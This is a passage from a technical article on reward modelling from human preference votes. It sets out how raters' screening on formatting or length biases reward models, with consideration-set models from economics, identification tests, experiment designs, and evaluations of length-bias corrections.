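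|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50 | 6 | 44 | 89% |
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 67% |
| 2 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 53% |

The weighting leaves only the comparisons in each row, and the log of their odds recovers the true gap. In the first row, log(6/44) is about −2, which puts the formatted answer behind, whereas a fit to the raw votes would have put it slightly ahead.

The table starts from the correct λ, but EM has to estimate it. Although a round of EM never makes the recorded votes less probable, the algorithm can stop at wrong values that fit equally well. Given only the middle row's 75 wins and 25 losses, EM started at λ = 0.2 and Δ = 0 ends at λ = 0.25 and Δ = 0.69, which also predict a 75% win rate. Richer data can determine λ only if the model is identifiable from them.

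A developer can do this with a neural network by standard training on the two-stage loss, without a separate algorithm. For a vote won by the only passing answer, that loss is −log(λ + (1 − λ)σ(d)), where d is the difference in choice utility. Its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − r)(1 − σ(d)), which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry gradient multiplied by 1 − r, so training discounts these votes in the same way as step 3.

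This discounting can preserve the model's errors. As the model's score for a formatted answer falls, r approaches 1 and votes for that answer stop counting. If raters chose the answer for a useful example that the score didn't reflect, the model would attribute their votes to screening, and those votes would do little to correct the score. Starting from scores fitted to pairs with matching formatting should help, provided raters really compare the answers in those pairs.

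### How many sets there are

J options have 2^J − 1 possible consideration sets, which is 3 for two answers, 15 for four, 511 for nine and about 2.5 × 10^30 for 101. Independent survival needs only J probabilities, but it assumes that whether a rater considers one option does not depend on which others they consider.

Chib and Shimizu (2025), in *Scalable Estimation of Multinomial Response Models with Random Consideration Sets*, avoid both problems by mixing several independent models:

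Q(C) = Σ_h ω_h · Π_{j in C} q_hj · Π_{j not in C} (1 − q_hj).

Here h labels a type of person, ω_h is the share of that type, and q_hj is the probability that this type considers option j. The model relies on an existing result that a mixture with enough types can match any distribution over consideration sets. With K types and J options, it has K·J + K − 1 parameters, so five types and 101 options need 509.

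The shared screen is a simple case with two types of rater. Hurried raters, who make up a share λ, consider only the answers with the cue, while careful raters consider every answer. If no answer has the cue, hurried raters compare them all too. A model with one type of rater can't represent this. In simulations where certain products tended to enter consideration sets together, Chib and Shimizu found that the one-type model's squared errors were in some cases about ten times as large as the mixture model's.

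For each person, Chib and Shimizu's algorithm repeatedly proposes adding one option to the set the person considers, or dropping one, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new set explains that person's choices. It therefore also avoids listing every possible set. Any set that lacks an option the person has chosen gets zero probability, which eliminates most sets quickly. In one simulation, a person considered options 1, 3 and 4 out of four. After ten choices they had picked only 1 and 4, and the algorithm gave the true set a probability of 11%. On the eleventh choice they picked option 3, and the probability rose to 97%. Chib and Shimizu then applied the method to weekly purchases of 101 brands of cereal.

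The method mentioned earlier, which fits an ordinary logit model to the options a person has chosen before, also avoids listing the sets. Guevara (2022) explains in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"* why this method relies on a long and stable history of choices. Options a person picks often are more likely to enter the reconstructed set, which generally calls for a correction, but the correction cancels out when the history is long and stable.

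The number of sets is hardly an obstacle in AI rating. A computer can easily sum over 15 sets or even 511, and a single cutoff on one cue allows far fewer. If raters only impose a minimum length, four answers of different lengths give at most four non-empty sets: all four, the longest three, the longest two and the longest one.

The lack of repetition matters more. Cereal buyers choose from much the same brands every week, but a rater normally sees an answer only once, so nobody can estimate that answer's own probability of surviving screening. The model has to predict survival from cues. It can learn a rater's screening rule, such as a personal minimum length, across prompts, but only if the data show which labels came from the same rater. The Community Alignment dataset averages about 65 choices per rater, compared with 12 per person in the camera study, so the amount of data may not be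 the problem.

### Editing features in decisions about kidneys

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) is closer to preference learning for AI, but it uses a different kind of two-stage model, in which neither stage discards an option. People chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as each patient's number of dependents and the years of life they would gain. The model's first stage edits each fact, for instance by treating any number of dependents above zero as the same. The second stage adds up the edited facts for each patient and compares the totals, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula.

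The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, and to five simulated people who followed known rules of thumb. They trained each model on 70% of a person's choices and tested it on the rest.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry baseline | 90% | 78% | 77% |
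| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model beat the Bradley-Terry baseline by 12 points in Study Two, but logistic regression is the more informative comparison because it is itself a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on the patients' features. The two-stage model beat logistic regression by at most one point with real people, and accuracy varied between people by five or six points. Its lead was four points with the simulated people, who were designed to use thresholds.

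The two-stage model was more useful for showing how people decided. For one participant, it showed that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression did not capture either pattern. For a simulated person who gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, the two-stage model recovered the six-year threshold.

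This model would not separate screening from preference in votes on AI answers, because it gives each option a single score. Cousins and colleagues derive that score from a few axioms, one of which says that the win rates of x over y and y over z determine the win rate of x over z. Screened votes break this axiom. A formatted answer and a better plain one can beat a weak plain answer equally often, but because of screening, the formatted one beats a strong plain answer more often than the better plain one does. So a model that edits features could learn that length stops mattering above 100 words, but it would still treat the jump in score at 100 words as a gain in value.

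Researchers fitted the models in this section to data on cameras, cereals, train journeys and kidney patients, not to comparisons of language-model answers. The case for using them in reward modelling therefore rests on evidence from other fields and on the algebra.

### What should the developer optimize?

A two-stage model gives a developer separate estimates of survival and choice utility, but the developer still has to choose one target for training the language model. That target could be choice utility alone, choice utility only among answers that pass the screen, or predicted approval, which is the share of votes an answer is expected to win against some rival.

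Which answer scores higher can depend on the target. The table compares a plain answer of quality 2 with a formatted answer of quality 1. To calculate predicted approval, each is paired with a rival, a plain answer of quality 1.

| Target | Plain, quality 2 | Formatted, quality 1 | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice utility | 2 | 1 | plain |
| Choice utility among answers that pass | excluded | 1 | formatted |
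| Predicted approval, λ = 0.25 | 73% | 62.5% | plain |
| Predicted approval, λ = 0.5 | 73% | 75% | formatted |

Choice utility is the natural target if raters screen to save effort. It estimates which answer they would prefer after reading both, and it does not reward a language model for adding headings to a weak explanation.

But choice utility describes only the answers that people compare after screening. In the camera model with minimum cutoffs, it rose slightly with price because the cutoffs already accounted for buyers' dislike of expensive cameras. A shop that maximized it would raise prices without limit. Similarly, raters might reject any answer over 500 words but prefer more detail among the rest. Choice utility would then rise with length, and a language model trained on it alone could write answers of several thousand words, which these raters would reject.

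Restricting the target to answers that pass prevents this. In the KL-penalized formula, the restriction sets the probability of failing answers to zero and weights the others by e^(u/τ) as usual. An answer gets no credit for exceeding the cutoff, so a minimum of 100 words gives a 1,050-word answer no advantage over a 350-word one. The restriction also fits real requirements, such as a word limit in the prompt. It may reduce quality very little when cues are easy to add, since a model that can put headings on its quality-2 answer can still give that answer when headings are required.

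The drawback is that the restriction applies everywhere. If the cue is formatting, the trained model will format every answer, including those that read better as plain prose, even if raters screened only to get through their queue. Turning the restriction into a penalty of log φ would soften it, but Bierlaire and colleagues tested this shortcut, and it lets the model trade quality against formatting again.

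A developer can check predicted approval against new votes, which isn't possible with choice utility. Predicted approval also accounts for users who skim the way raters do, which matters because even a good answer is of little use if nobody reads it. But it includes the whole cue bonus again, so training on it would repeat the original mistake with a more accurate model of the votes. The ranking of answers can also change with the rival they are compared against, so the developer has to decide which rivals to include.

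Votes alone can't show which target is right. In the working-paper version of their article, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) describe two people with the same choice probabilities. One sometimes fails to notice an option, and the other is sometimes not in the mood for it. If a restaurant serves each of them that option by mistake, the first is pleased and the second is annoyed. Similarly, a plain answer that raters pass over could be one they failed to notice or one they didn't want.

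The choice of target should therefore depend on why raters use the cue, and it can differ from one cue or prompt to another. When the user has set a word limit, the developer should keep the limit and maximize choice utility within it. When raters use formatting to save time or to guess at quality, choice utility alone is the better target, as long as the trained model's answers stay close to the kinds raters compared. Predicted approval is better for forecasting how a new model will do in side-by-side votes than for training it.

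## Data that can tell screening from preference

A two-stage model can separate screening from preference only if the two would produce different data, and with ordinary preference labels they often don't.

### Screeners and enthusiasts

Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, compares models in which people overlook some options with models in which they consider every option. In both, an option's utility has an observed part and a random part that differs between people. Allen shows that if the observed part varies only within limits, the two kinds of model can produce the same choices.

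A person who never considers an option behaves as if its utility were minus infinity. If the observed part of utility is bounded, a large enough finite penalty has the same effect.

For example, suppose every quality gap in a dataset lies between −5 and 5, and half of the raters always screen on formatting. Now suppose enthusiasts replace those screeners. They read every answer closely and value formatting at 20. No quality gap can outweigh 20, so an enthusiast picks the formatted answer whenever only one answer is formatted, and compares the answers on quality when the formatting matches. A screener does the same, so the formatted answer's win rate is λ + (1 − λ)σ(Δ) with either group, and no number of votes can distinguish them.

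Checking the votes for loops doesn't help either, because a mix of enthusiasts and indifferent raters produces the same misfit as a mix of screeners and careful raters.

The equivalence assumes that the quality gaps are bounded and that whether a rater screens doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. If the developer could show pairs with a gap below −20, the enthusiasts would switch to the plain answer and the screeners would not. But real answers are unlikely to differ that much, and a rater would probably notice at a glance if one were gibberish.

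### Any values fit the votes

Xing proves a similar result for limited attention. In that model, the log-odds of a vote are η + βΔ, where η is a default and β measures attention. Pick any values for the answers and any attention levels. Then set the default for each pair to

η = ℓ − βΔ,

where ℓ is the observed log-odds. The model now fits every vote perfectly, whatever values we picked.

In the loan example, B wins 56% of the votes, so ℓ is 0.24. If A is really better by 2 and raters pay full attention (β = 1), a default of 2.24 towards B explains the votes. If B is really better by 3, a default of 2.76 towards A explains them equally well.

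Ruling out defaults helps only partly. Any values that rank each pair as the majority did will still fit the votes, because the attention level can be set to ℓ/Δ. For example, B could be better by 0.24 with full attention, or by 2.4 with a tenth of it. We could then infer from the votes which answer is better but not by how much, and for the loan answers we would infer the wrong one.

Xing's proof gives each pair its own default and attention level, which is a lot of freedom. The screening model has one λ for all pairs, and this restriction can be enough to identify it. In the earlier example with three answers, the plain answer c beats the plain answer b 88% of the time, so c is better by 2. Against the formatted answer a, b wins 25% of the votes and c wins 44%. Write x for a's lead over b in quality. The model implies that

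(1 − λ)σ(−x) = 0.25 and (1 − λ)σ(2 − x) = 0.44.

Dividing the second equation by the first removes λ and leaves a ratio of 1.76, which only x = 0 can produce, so λ = 0.5. If the noise is logistic and λ is constant, three win rates are therefore enough to recover both the screening rate and the fact that a and b are equally good. But the data can't show whether the raters behind this λ are screeners or enthusiasts.

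*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the general form of the problem. It models a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A rater who picks B could value B and choose well, value nothing and pick B out of habit, or dislike B and reliably choose the answer they like less.

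Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not exclude the last two, even though they sound absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. Some degenerate explanations, such as a planner that ignores the reward, are even simpler.

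They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that observation alone can't supply. Some of these are easy to accept, so the problem isn't hopeless. For example, few people would object to assuming that raters don't systematically pick the answer they like least.

### What votes on two answers still reveal

Under modest assumptions, votes on pairs reveal which answer is better if the developer knows the screening rate. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, studies a person who considers only option 1 with probability γ₁, only option 0 with probability γ₀, and otherwise both. Option 1 then has the higher utility, apart from random noise, exactly when its share of the choices is above

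1/2 + (γ₁ − γ₀)/2.

The noise can follow any distribution that treats the two options symmetrically, not just the logistic, but which options the person considers must not depend on their utilities. For raters who screen on formatting, γ₁ is λ and γ₀ is zero, so the formatted answer is better only if it wins more than (1 + λ)/2 of the votes. At λ = 0.5, it needs 75% instead of 50%. The loan answer B wins 56%, so it is better only if raters screen in less than about 12% of comparisons.

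Komarova also points out that option 1's share can never fall below γ₁ or rise above 1 − γ₀. Developers can use this to put an upper limit on λ by pairing well-formatted answers that contain serious errors deep in the text with excellent plain answers. If the formatted answers win 8% of the votes, raters screen on formatting in at most 8% of such comparisons, assuming λ is the same for all of these pairs.

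A high share is harder to interpret. If the bad formatted answers win 40% of the time, raters may be screening, they may have missed the errors while reading, or some of them may be enthusiasts.

### Loops in the Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the loop criterion described earlier to votes from Chatbot Arena. The dataset had 57,477 comparisons among 64 language models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the comparisons, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

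The part of the log-odds that runs around loops made up 4.2% of the total sum of squares, weighted by number of votes. Chance alone produces some of this, so Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores, simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from them and measured the loop part in each. It averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the simulations. Chance alone would produce a loop part of 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

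The result depends somewhat on how one treats the data. It holds if the minimum is 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). Counting each tie as half a win for both models weakens it to p = 0.06, and it is no longer significant when the minimum is low enough to include pairs with few votes. The misfit is also small. After a rough correction for chance, using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

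As Xing acknowledges, loops can also come from pooling votes on different prompts or from different raters. Suppose half the prompts are about coding, where three language models have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are about writing, where their scores are equal. Across all prompts, the best model beats the middle one 69% of the time, the middle one beats the worst just as often, and the best beats the worst 74% of the time. The log-odds around this loop sum to 0.55, even though every rater read everything and a single score per model fits each kind of prompt perfectly. The Arena result is therefore good evidence against a single score for each model, but very weak evidence of screening.

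### Changing how often raters screen

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that rating data contain anything from stable preferences to no preference at all, and that the field has no tools yet to tell where a given label falls. Economists have several methods for the related problem of unknown consideration sets, where the analyst doesn't know which options a person considered, but all of them need information that an ordinary label doesn't contain.

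One method uses a variable that changes how often people screen without changing what they value. Wang's *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and Somaini that uses one set of variables to shift preferences and another to shift the available options. A developer could apply this method by giving randomly chosen raters a tighter deadline.

Suppose raters screen in 25% of comparisons without the deadline and in 50% with it. A plain answer's win rate against a formatted one is (1 − λ)σ(−Δ), where λ is the screening rate and Δ is the quality gap. The deadline therefore multiplies the win rate by 0.50/0.75, or two thirds, regardless of the quality gap.

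| Quality gap Δ | Plain answer wins, no deadline | With deadline, if it increases screening | With deadline, if it increases the taste for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 66% | 44% | 52% |
| 0 | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 6.0% | 5.2% |

The last column instead assumes that the deadline adds a constant to the log-odds in favour of formatting, with the constant chosen to match the middle row. The two explanations' predictions differ most when the formatted answer is bad, so the developer should include many such pairs.

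The ratio alone doesn't determine λ, because a factor of two thirds fits a rise in λ from 25% to 50% but also one from zero to 33%. The deadline may also make raters read less carefully when they do compare the answers, which would change the measured quality gap. A developer could check for this with pairs whose formatting matches, because a deadline that only affects screening wouldn't change the votes on them.

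### Changing the number of answers

Screening and taste also predict different results when raters choose among more than two answers. If the answers are equally good and only one is formatted, raters who screen half the time choose it in 75% of pairs and 62.5% of sets of four. If all raters instead value formatting at 1.10, they still choose it in 75% of pairs but in only 50% of sets of four. However, the earlier mix of enthusiasts and indifferent raters would also give 62.5%, so this test rules out only a taste that all raters share.

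Manzini and Mariotti model a person who picks the best option they notice, and prove that choices from different menus determine both how the person ranks the options and how likely they are to notice each one. In the earlier example, A wins 40% and B 54% when the menu has only those two, and adding C leaves A at 40% but cuts B to 11%. Since C takes votes from B and none from A, it must rank between them. B keeps a fifth of its votes, so raters must notice C 80% of the time.

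These methods assume that the same kinds of people see each menu. Wang gives the example of a food-delivery app with a sushi restaurant, a pizzeria and an expensive second sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Half of the customers prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app usually shows the expensive restaurant to the sushi lovers and hides it from the others. Among people who see it, 90% order from the first sushi restaurant, compared with 10% of those who don't. An analyst could conclude that the expensive restaurant makes the first one look more attractive, although it has no effect on anybody.

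Wang proves that if menus can depend on people's preferences in this way, rational people can produce any pattern of choices. Knowing how often each menu was shown restores some information about preferences. In the delivery example, this shows that between 45% and 50% of all customers would choose the first sushi restaurant if everyone saw all three.

A developer who shows two answers for easy prompts and four for difficult ones has the same problem. The developer can fix it by choosing the number of answers at random for each prompt and rater. Even then, the screening rate λ may rise with the number of answers shown. If it does, votes on four answers would still show that raters screen, but wouldn't give the value of λ for pairs.

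### When one answer's opening decides whether raters read the other

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, use a symmetry that holds when people consider every option. If A becomes slightly better, B loses as much share as A would lose if B improved by the same amount. The symmetry fails if the change also affects which options people consider.

Suppose raters always read A, which appears first, and read B only if A's opening doesn't satisfy them. At present they read B 60% of the time and, when they do, find the two equally good, so B wins 30% of the votes. Improving A's opening by 0.1 on the log-odds scale has two effects:

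- A wins more of the comparisons, which costs B about 1.5 percentage points.
- Raters now read B only 57% of the time, which costs B another 1.5 points.

Improving B's opening by 0.1 lowers A's share by only the 1.5 points from the comparisons, because raters see B's opening only after deciding to read B. The two effects therefore differ by 1.5 points. Dividing this difference by B's share of 30% gives 5%, which is the proportional fall in how often raters read B, from 60% to 57%. The developer can calculate this fall from votes alone. In the working-paper version, Abaluck and Adams (2017) report a lab experiment in which they recovered both preferences and consideration probabilities from people's final choices alone.

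The method detects screening only when the developer changes a feature that affects screening. If raters screen on formatting at any constant rate and the developer improves the explanations, the effects on the two answers remain symmetric. The developer has to vary the suspected cue in small steps, and each change must be worth the same in either answer. That is easy to arrange for prices but harder for opening sentences.

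### Response times and gaze

Response times are easy to record and could reveal votes that came too quickly for a full comparison. A rater who votes within ten seconds on two 300-word answers can't have read both. The share of such votes is a lower limit on how often raters vote without reading both answers in full, but it doesn't show whether they screened or stopped reading at the first difference.

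*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological theory of quick choices. Noisy evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other until it reaches a boundary b in either direction. The drift v, which is the difference in utility, sets how fast the evidence builds up. The person picks the first option with probability σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula if we ignore the time taken.

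They prove that response times can be used to recover raters' average preference when raters disagree, even if each anonymous rater votes only once. Votes alone are not enough. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between sooner and later rewards, their method did as well as one given the true boundary. A choice-only method stopped improving before it reached the right answer.

The theory also provides a test for screening. For a given drift and boundary, the choice and the response time are independent. So if all raters value formatting at 1.10 and the answers are otherwise equal, the formatted answer should win 75% of both the quick and the slow votes. If half the votes come from screening, the formatted answer should win nearly all the quick votes and about half the slow ones.

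However, Echenique and colleagues assume that all raters have the same boundary. A rater who screens needs very little evidence before voting, so their boundary is lower. If the developer assumes a shared boundary, the method will treat the quick vote as a strong preference and may give the formatted answer even more credit than an ordinary reward model would. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models using response times as a rough signal of preference strength, so it may have the same problem with screened votes. In its tests, this gave better estimates of preference strength than choices alone, but the paper leaves large-scale tests on language models to future work.

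Xing analysed an experiment in which both the right answer and the response time are known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. On average, they took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, which is still little but far more than the choice carried.

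People also differed in how sensitive they were to the same difference. One step raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and by 2.70 for the most sensitive.

The experiment also recorded eye movements. For the same difference in angle, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in the angle. This doesn't show that looking caused the choice, since people may look longer at an option they already favour. For text, gaze would be most useful for checking whether the rater looked at the second answer's explanation at all. A rater who never looked at it can't have compared it, though one who did may not have read it properly.

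These results come from a task of judging angles, which takes a second or two and has a correct answer. Reading times for AI answers depend much more on length, difficulty and interruptions, so a developer would need to compare votes on texts of similar length. Echenique and colleagues say that adding response times to preference datasets would take very little work.

### Letting raters reject both answers

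Some rating pages let people vote that both answers are bad. These votes can reveal screening that an ordinary choice between the two would hide. If raters often reject both answers when the answers are plain and experts consider them excellent, the raters are probably ruling them out by their appearance.

Even when raters can reject both answers, their votes on a single pair don't show which answer they value more. Suppose A wins 40% of the votes, B wins 54%, and raters reject both in the other 6%. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, these shares fit raters who rank A above B and consider A 40% of the time and B 90% of the time. They also fit raters who rank B above A and consider A 87% of the time and B 54% of the time.

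Showing raters only A and asking whether it is acceptable would separate the two explanations, because 40% would accept it under the first and 87% under the second. This assumes that raters apply the same standard to one answer as to two, and they may well be more lenient when they see no alternative.

Raters may also vote against both answers after considering them carefully. Raters who read two wrong explanations should reject both, so these votes are evidence of screening only when independent readers have judged the answers good.

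### Making raters read both answers

The most direct approach is to assign some raters at random to a version of the task in which they must read both answers before voting. For example, the page could show each answer separately and ask a question about its content. If P is the formatted answer's win rate in the ordinary task and P_full is its win rate after full reading, then

λ = (P − P_full) / (1 − P_full).

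For the loan answers, B wins 56% of ordinary votes and 12% of votes cast after full reading. The formula gives a screening rate of 0.44/0.88, or 0.5.

Unlike ordinary votes, this experiment can separate screeners from enthusiasts. Enthusiasts have already read both answers, so they would keep voting for the formatted one, while screeners would start to judge the explanations.

It assumes that required reading changes only how much raters read. But a question about the content may shift raters' attention from readability to accuracy, so they undervalue formatting they would normally appreciate. The developer can reduce this problem by asking general questions, such as what the answer recommends, and using the same page layout in both versions. Raters may also look for the part that answers the question and skip the rest.

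Treating the vote after full reading as the rater's real preference is also one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The assumption seems reasonable for raters who would have read more if reading took no effort, but less clearly so for an answer that people will only ever skim.

### A worked test for length

Suppose a developer finds that the longer answer wins 75% of the votes when the shorter one has fewer than 100 words. This may be because raters screen out short answers, because they like longer ones, or because they read both and treat length as a sign of quality they can't check for themselves.

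The developer can't tell from the existing votes which explanation is right, partly because longer answers often contain more information. So the developer takes a few hundred answers and has a language model write two versions of each with the same content, one about 80 words long and the other about 160. A separate panel checks that neither version leaves anything out. Raters from the original pool then compare the two versions under different conditions.

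The table shows how often the longer version should win if only one explanation is true. It assumes a screening rate of 0.5 for the first explanation and a bonus of 1.10 for the other two, since each value makes the longer version win 75% of the time in the ordinary task.

| Condition | Screening | Taste for length | Length as a sign of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 75% | 75% | 75% |
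| Raters learn that chance decided which version is longer | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Raters must read both, with an expert's check of the content | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| One long version and three short ones | 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer version altered to be worse by 4 | 51% | 5% | depends on what raters notice |

Telling raters that the lengths were chosen at random removes any reason to infer quality from length. It doesn't change how pleasant a longer answer is to read, and it shouldn't stop raters who skip short answers out of habit. The third row includes an expert's check because a rater who can't judge an explanation may still rely on its length, even after reading every word.

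In the last row, screeners still pick the longer version about half the time, because they never see what is wrong with it. Raters who like length but read both versions almost always reject it. Raters who use length as a sign of quality could pick it anywhere from a few per cent to 75% of the time, depending on how much of the damage they notice. This row separates screening from taste very well but may not separate either from inferred quality.

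Real raters will probably show a mixture. Suppose the longer version wins 75% of votes in the ordinary task, 70% when raters know that chance decided the lengths, and 60% after full reading with the expert's check. The log-odds are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.41. Taste for length accounts for about 0.41 of the original 1.10. Of the remaining 0.69, about 0.25 comes from inferred quality and 0.44 from screening, at a rate of (0.70 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 25%.

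With 1,000 independent votes in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about 2 percentage points. The 10-point drop after full reading would be clear, but the 5-point drop from telling raters about the lengths would be only moderately convincing. If the same raters vote many times, the standard error will be larger.

The boundary between screening and inferred quality also isn't sharp. Some raters may skip short answers because they assume short answers are careless. If these raters believe what the developer tells them about the lengths, they may stop screening, and the calculation will count their votes as inferred quality. The estimate of taste doesn't have this problem because it comes only from votes cast after a full reading.

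The estimates apply only to answers of about these lengths. A developer who suspects that raters also rule out very long answers would need to repeat the test with versions of, say, 400 and 800 words.

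## Correcting the reward or the rating procedure

Developers usually correct a reward model for a cue without asking why raters favoured it. They lower the reward for long answers, retrain on different data or change how people rate. These corrections need no estimate of how often raters screen, so they are simpler than a two-stage model. We can use the earlier examples to calculate how well these corrections would work if raters do screen.

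### Subtracting a bonus

The simplest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses, for comparison, a length penalty of one point for every thousand characters. For a cue that an answer either has or lacks, the developer subtracts a constant.

Suppose raters screen on formatting half the time and the developer subtracts 1.10, the right amount for two equally good answers.

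| True quality gap Δ | Log-odds of the votes | After subtracting 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.04 | −1.06 |
| −2 | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 1.66 |

Because the cue bonus varies with the quality gap, the subtraction is right in only one row. A formatted answer that is worse by 4 now looks worse by 1.06, and no formatted answer can look worse by more than 1.10. Multiplying the corrected values by a single factor doesn't help either, since the second row needs a factor of 2.3 and the last row needs 1.2.

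The reward model fitted earlier to gaps of −2, 0 and 2 gave formatting a fixed bonus of 1.31 and each unit of quality 0.57. Subtracting 1.31 from the reward of formatted answers would put every pair in the right order, but quality would still be undervalued at 0.57 per unit. If it were undervalued equally on all prompts, a weaker KL penalty would make up for it. But suppose the answers to coding prompts often differ in formatting and the answers to other prompts don't. A model that learned the two kinds of prompt separately would then undervalue quality only on coding prompts, and no single KL penalty would suit both kinds.

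A penalty can also remove something raters want. In the earlier example where raters valued formatting at 0.5, the fitted gap was 1.46, and subtracting all of it would remove that 0.5 too. The developer may even subtract more than the fitted gap. If formatted answers in the developer's sample are better by 1 on average, their mean reward in the 0.57 model is 1.88 higher, with 1.31 coming from formatting and 0.57 from quality. Subtracting the full 1.88 leaves a formatted answer 0.57 below an equally good plain one.

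The shape of a length penalty matters too. In the minimum-length example, a flexible reward model learned a single step at 100 words. Subtracting 0.31 per 100 words from its rewards would put a 1,050-word answer 2.2 below a 350-word one, although raters like them equally. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts that, without assuming a straight line. Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve for the same purpose and report improvements on several benchmarks with both best-of-N and DPO. Subtracting a curve can remove the step at 100 words without penalizing longer answers, but it can also remove a step that reflects what raters want.

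### Balancing the data

Another approach is to change the training pairs so that length no longer predicts the winner. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and balanced each group so that the longer answer won half the time. On a dataset of technical questions from StackExchange, the model wrote shorter answers after training than before, and its answers did better in simulated comparisons. On another dataset, the length bias remained.

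In the formatting example, the formatted answer wins 75% of the votes, so to balance the data the developer has to discard two thirds of those wins, or half of the dataset. Discarding them at random divides the formatted answer's odds by three at every quality gap. This subtracts log 3 ≈ 1.10 from the log-odds, so balancing produces exactly the errors in the table above. A reward model fitted to the balanced votes gives formatting a bonus of 0.22 instead of 1.31, but its weight on quality hardly recovers, rising from 0.57 to 0.59.

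Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, train reward models on new pairs of responses, some with similar content but different lengths and others with different content but similar lengths. They report less length bias and more concise answers.

A developer could do the same for formatting with a dataset containing equal numbers of screened pairs, same-content pairs recorded as ties, and pairs with matching formatting that raters judge on quality. The fit then gives quality a weight of 0.67 and formatting a bonus of 0.58, so formatting can offset a quality deficit of about 0.86 units, down from 2.3. Leaving out the screened pairs would bring the weight to 1 and the bonus to 0. But the developer would have to be sure that formatting has no value of its own, because recording the same-content pairs as ties assumes this.

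### Separate heads for length and quality

ODIN, a method by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two output heads. During training, one head learns to correlate with response length, while the other learns to avoid that correlation. The developer then discards the length head and uses the other head's output as the reward.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, compared an uncorrected reward model with ODIN and with balanced data, using human comparisons from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset. They also tested their own method, which keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head that reads the prompt and sets how much length should count.

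| Reward model | Accuracy | Failures when the longer answer had won | Failures when the shorter answer had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Both standard corrections lowered accuracy and more than doubled failures in the third column. Bu and colleagues call those pairs "length-sensitive" and argue that the corrections removed a legitimate preference for detail. However, they sorted the pairs by which answer had won, not by what the prompt needed. Any model that relies less on length tends to fail more often where the longer answer won and less often where it lost. Judging by the uncorrected model's failure rates, the longer answer won roughly six times in ten, so always picking it would predict the votes about as well as either correction.

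We would also expect lower accuracy if the corrections had worked, because a model with the raters' true values can predict screened votes less well than a model fitted to those votes. The table therefore can't show whether accuracy fell from removing real preferences or from removing the effects of screening.

Results after reinforcement learning are more informative. GPT-4o compared answers from each corrected model with answers from the model trained on the uncorrected reward. The model trained on balanced data won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and the prompt-dependent method won 37% and lost 28%. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 with the uncorrected reward and 125 with balanced data, so balancing probably overcorrected. But language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers, which would count against the shortest ones.

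Making the weight on length depend on the prompt makes sense when a prompt sets a word limit or asks for detail. But it doesn't identify screening, because raters might skip short answers on the same prompts where long answers are common. The method also didn't always outperform an uncorrected reward model. Its accuracy was lower on the StackExchange data (59% against 61%) and with two other base models.

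### Editing neurons and reweighting pairs

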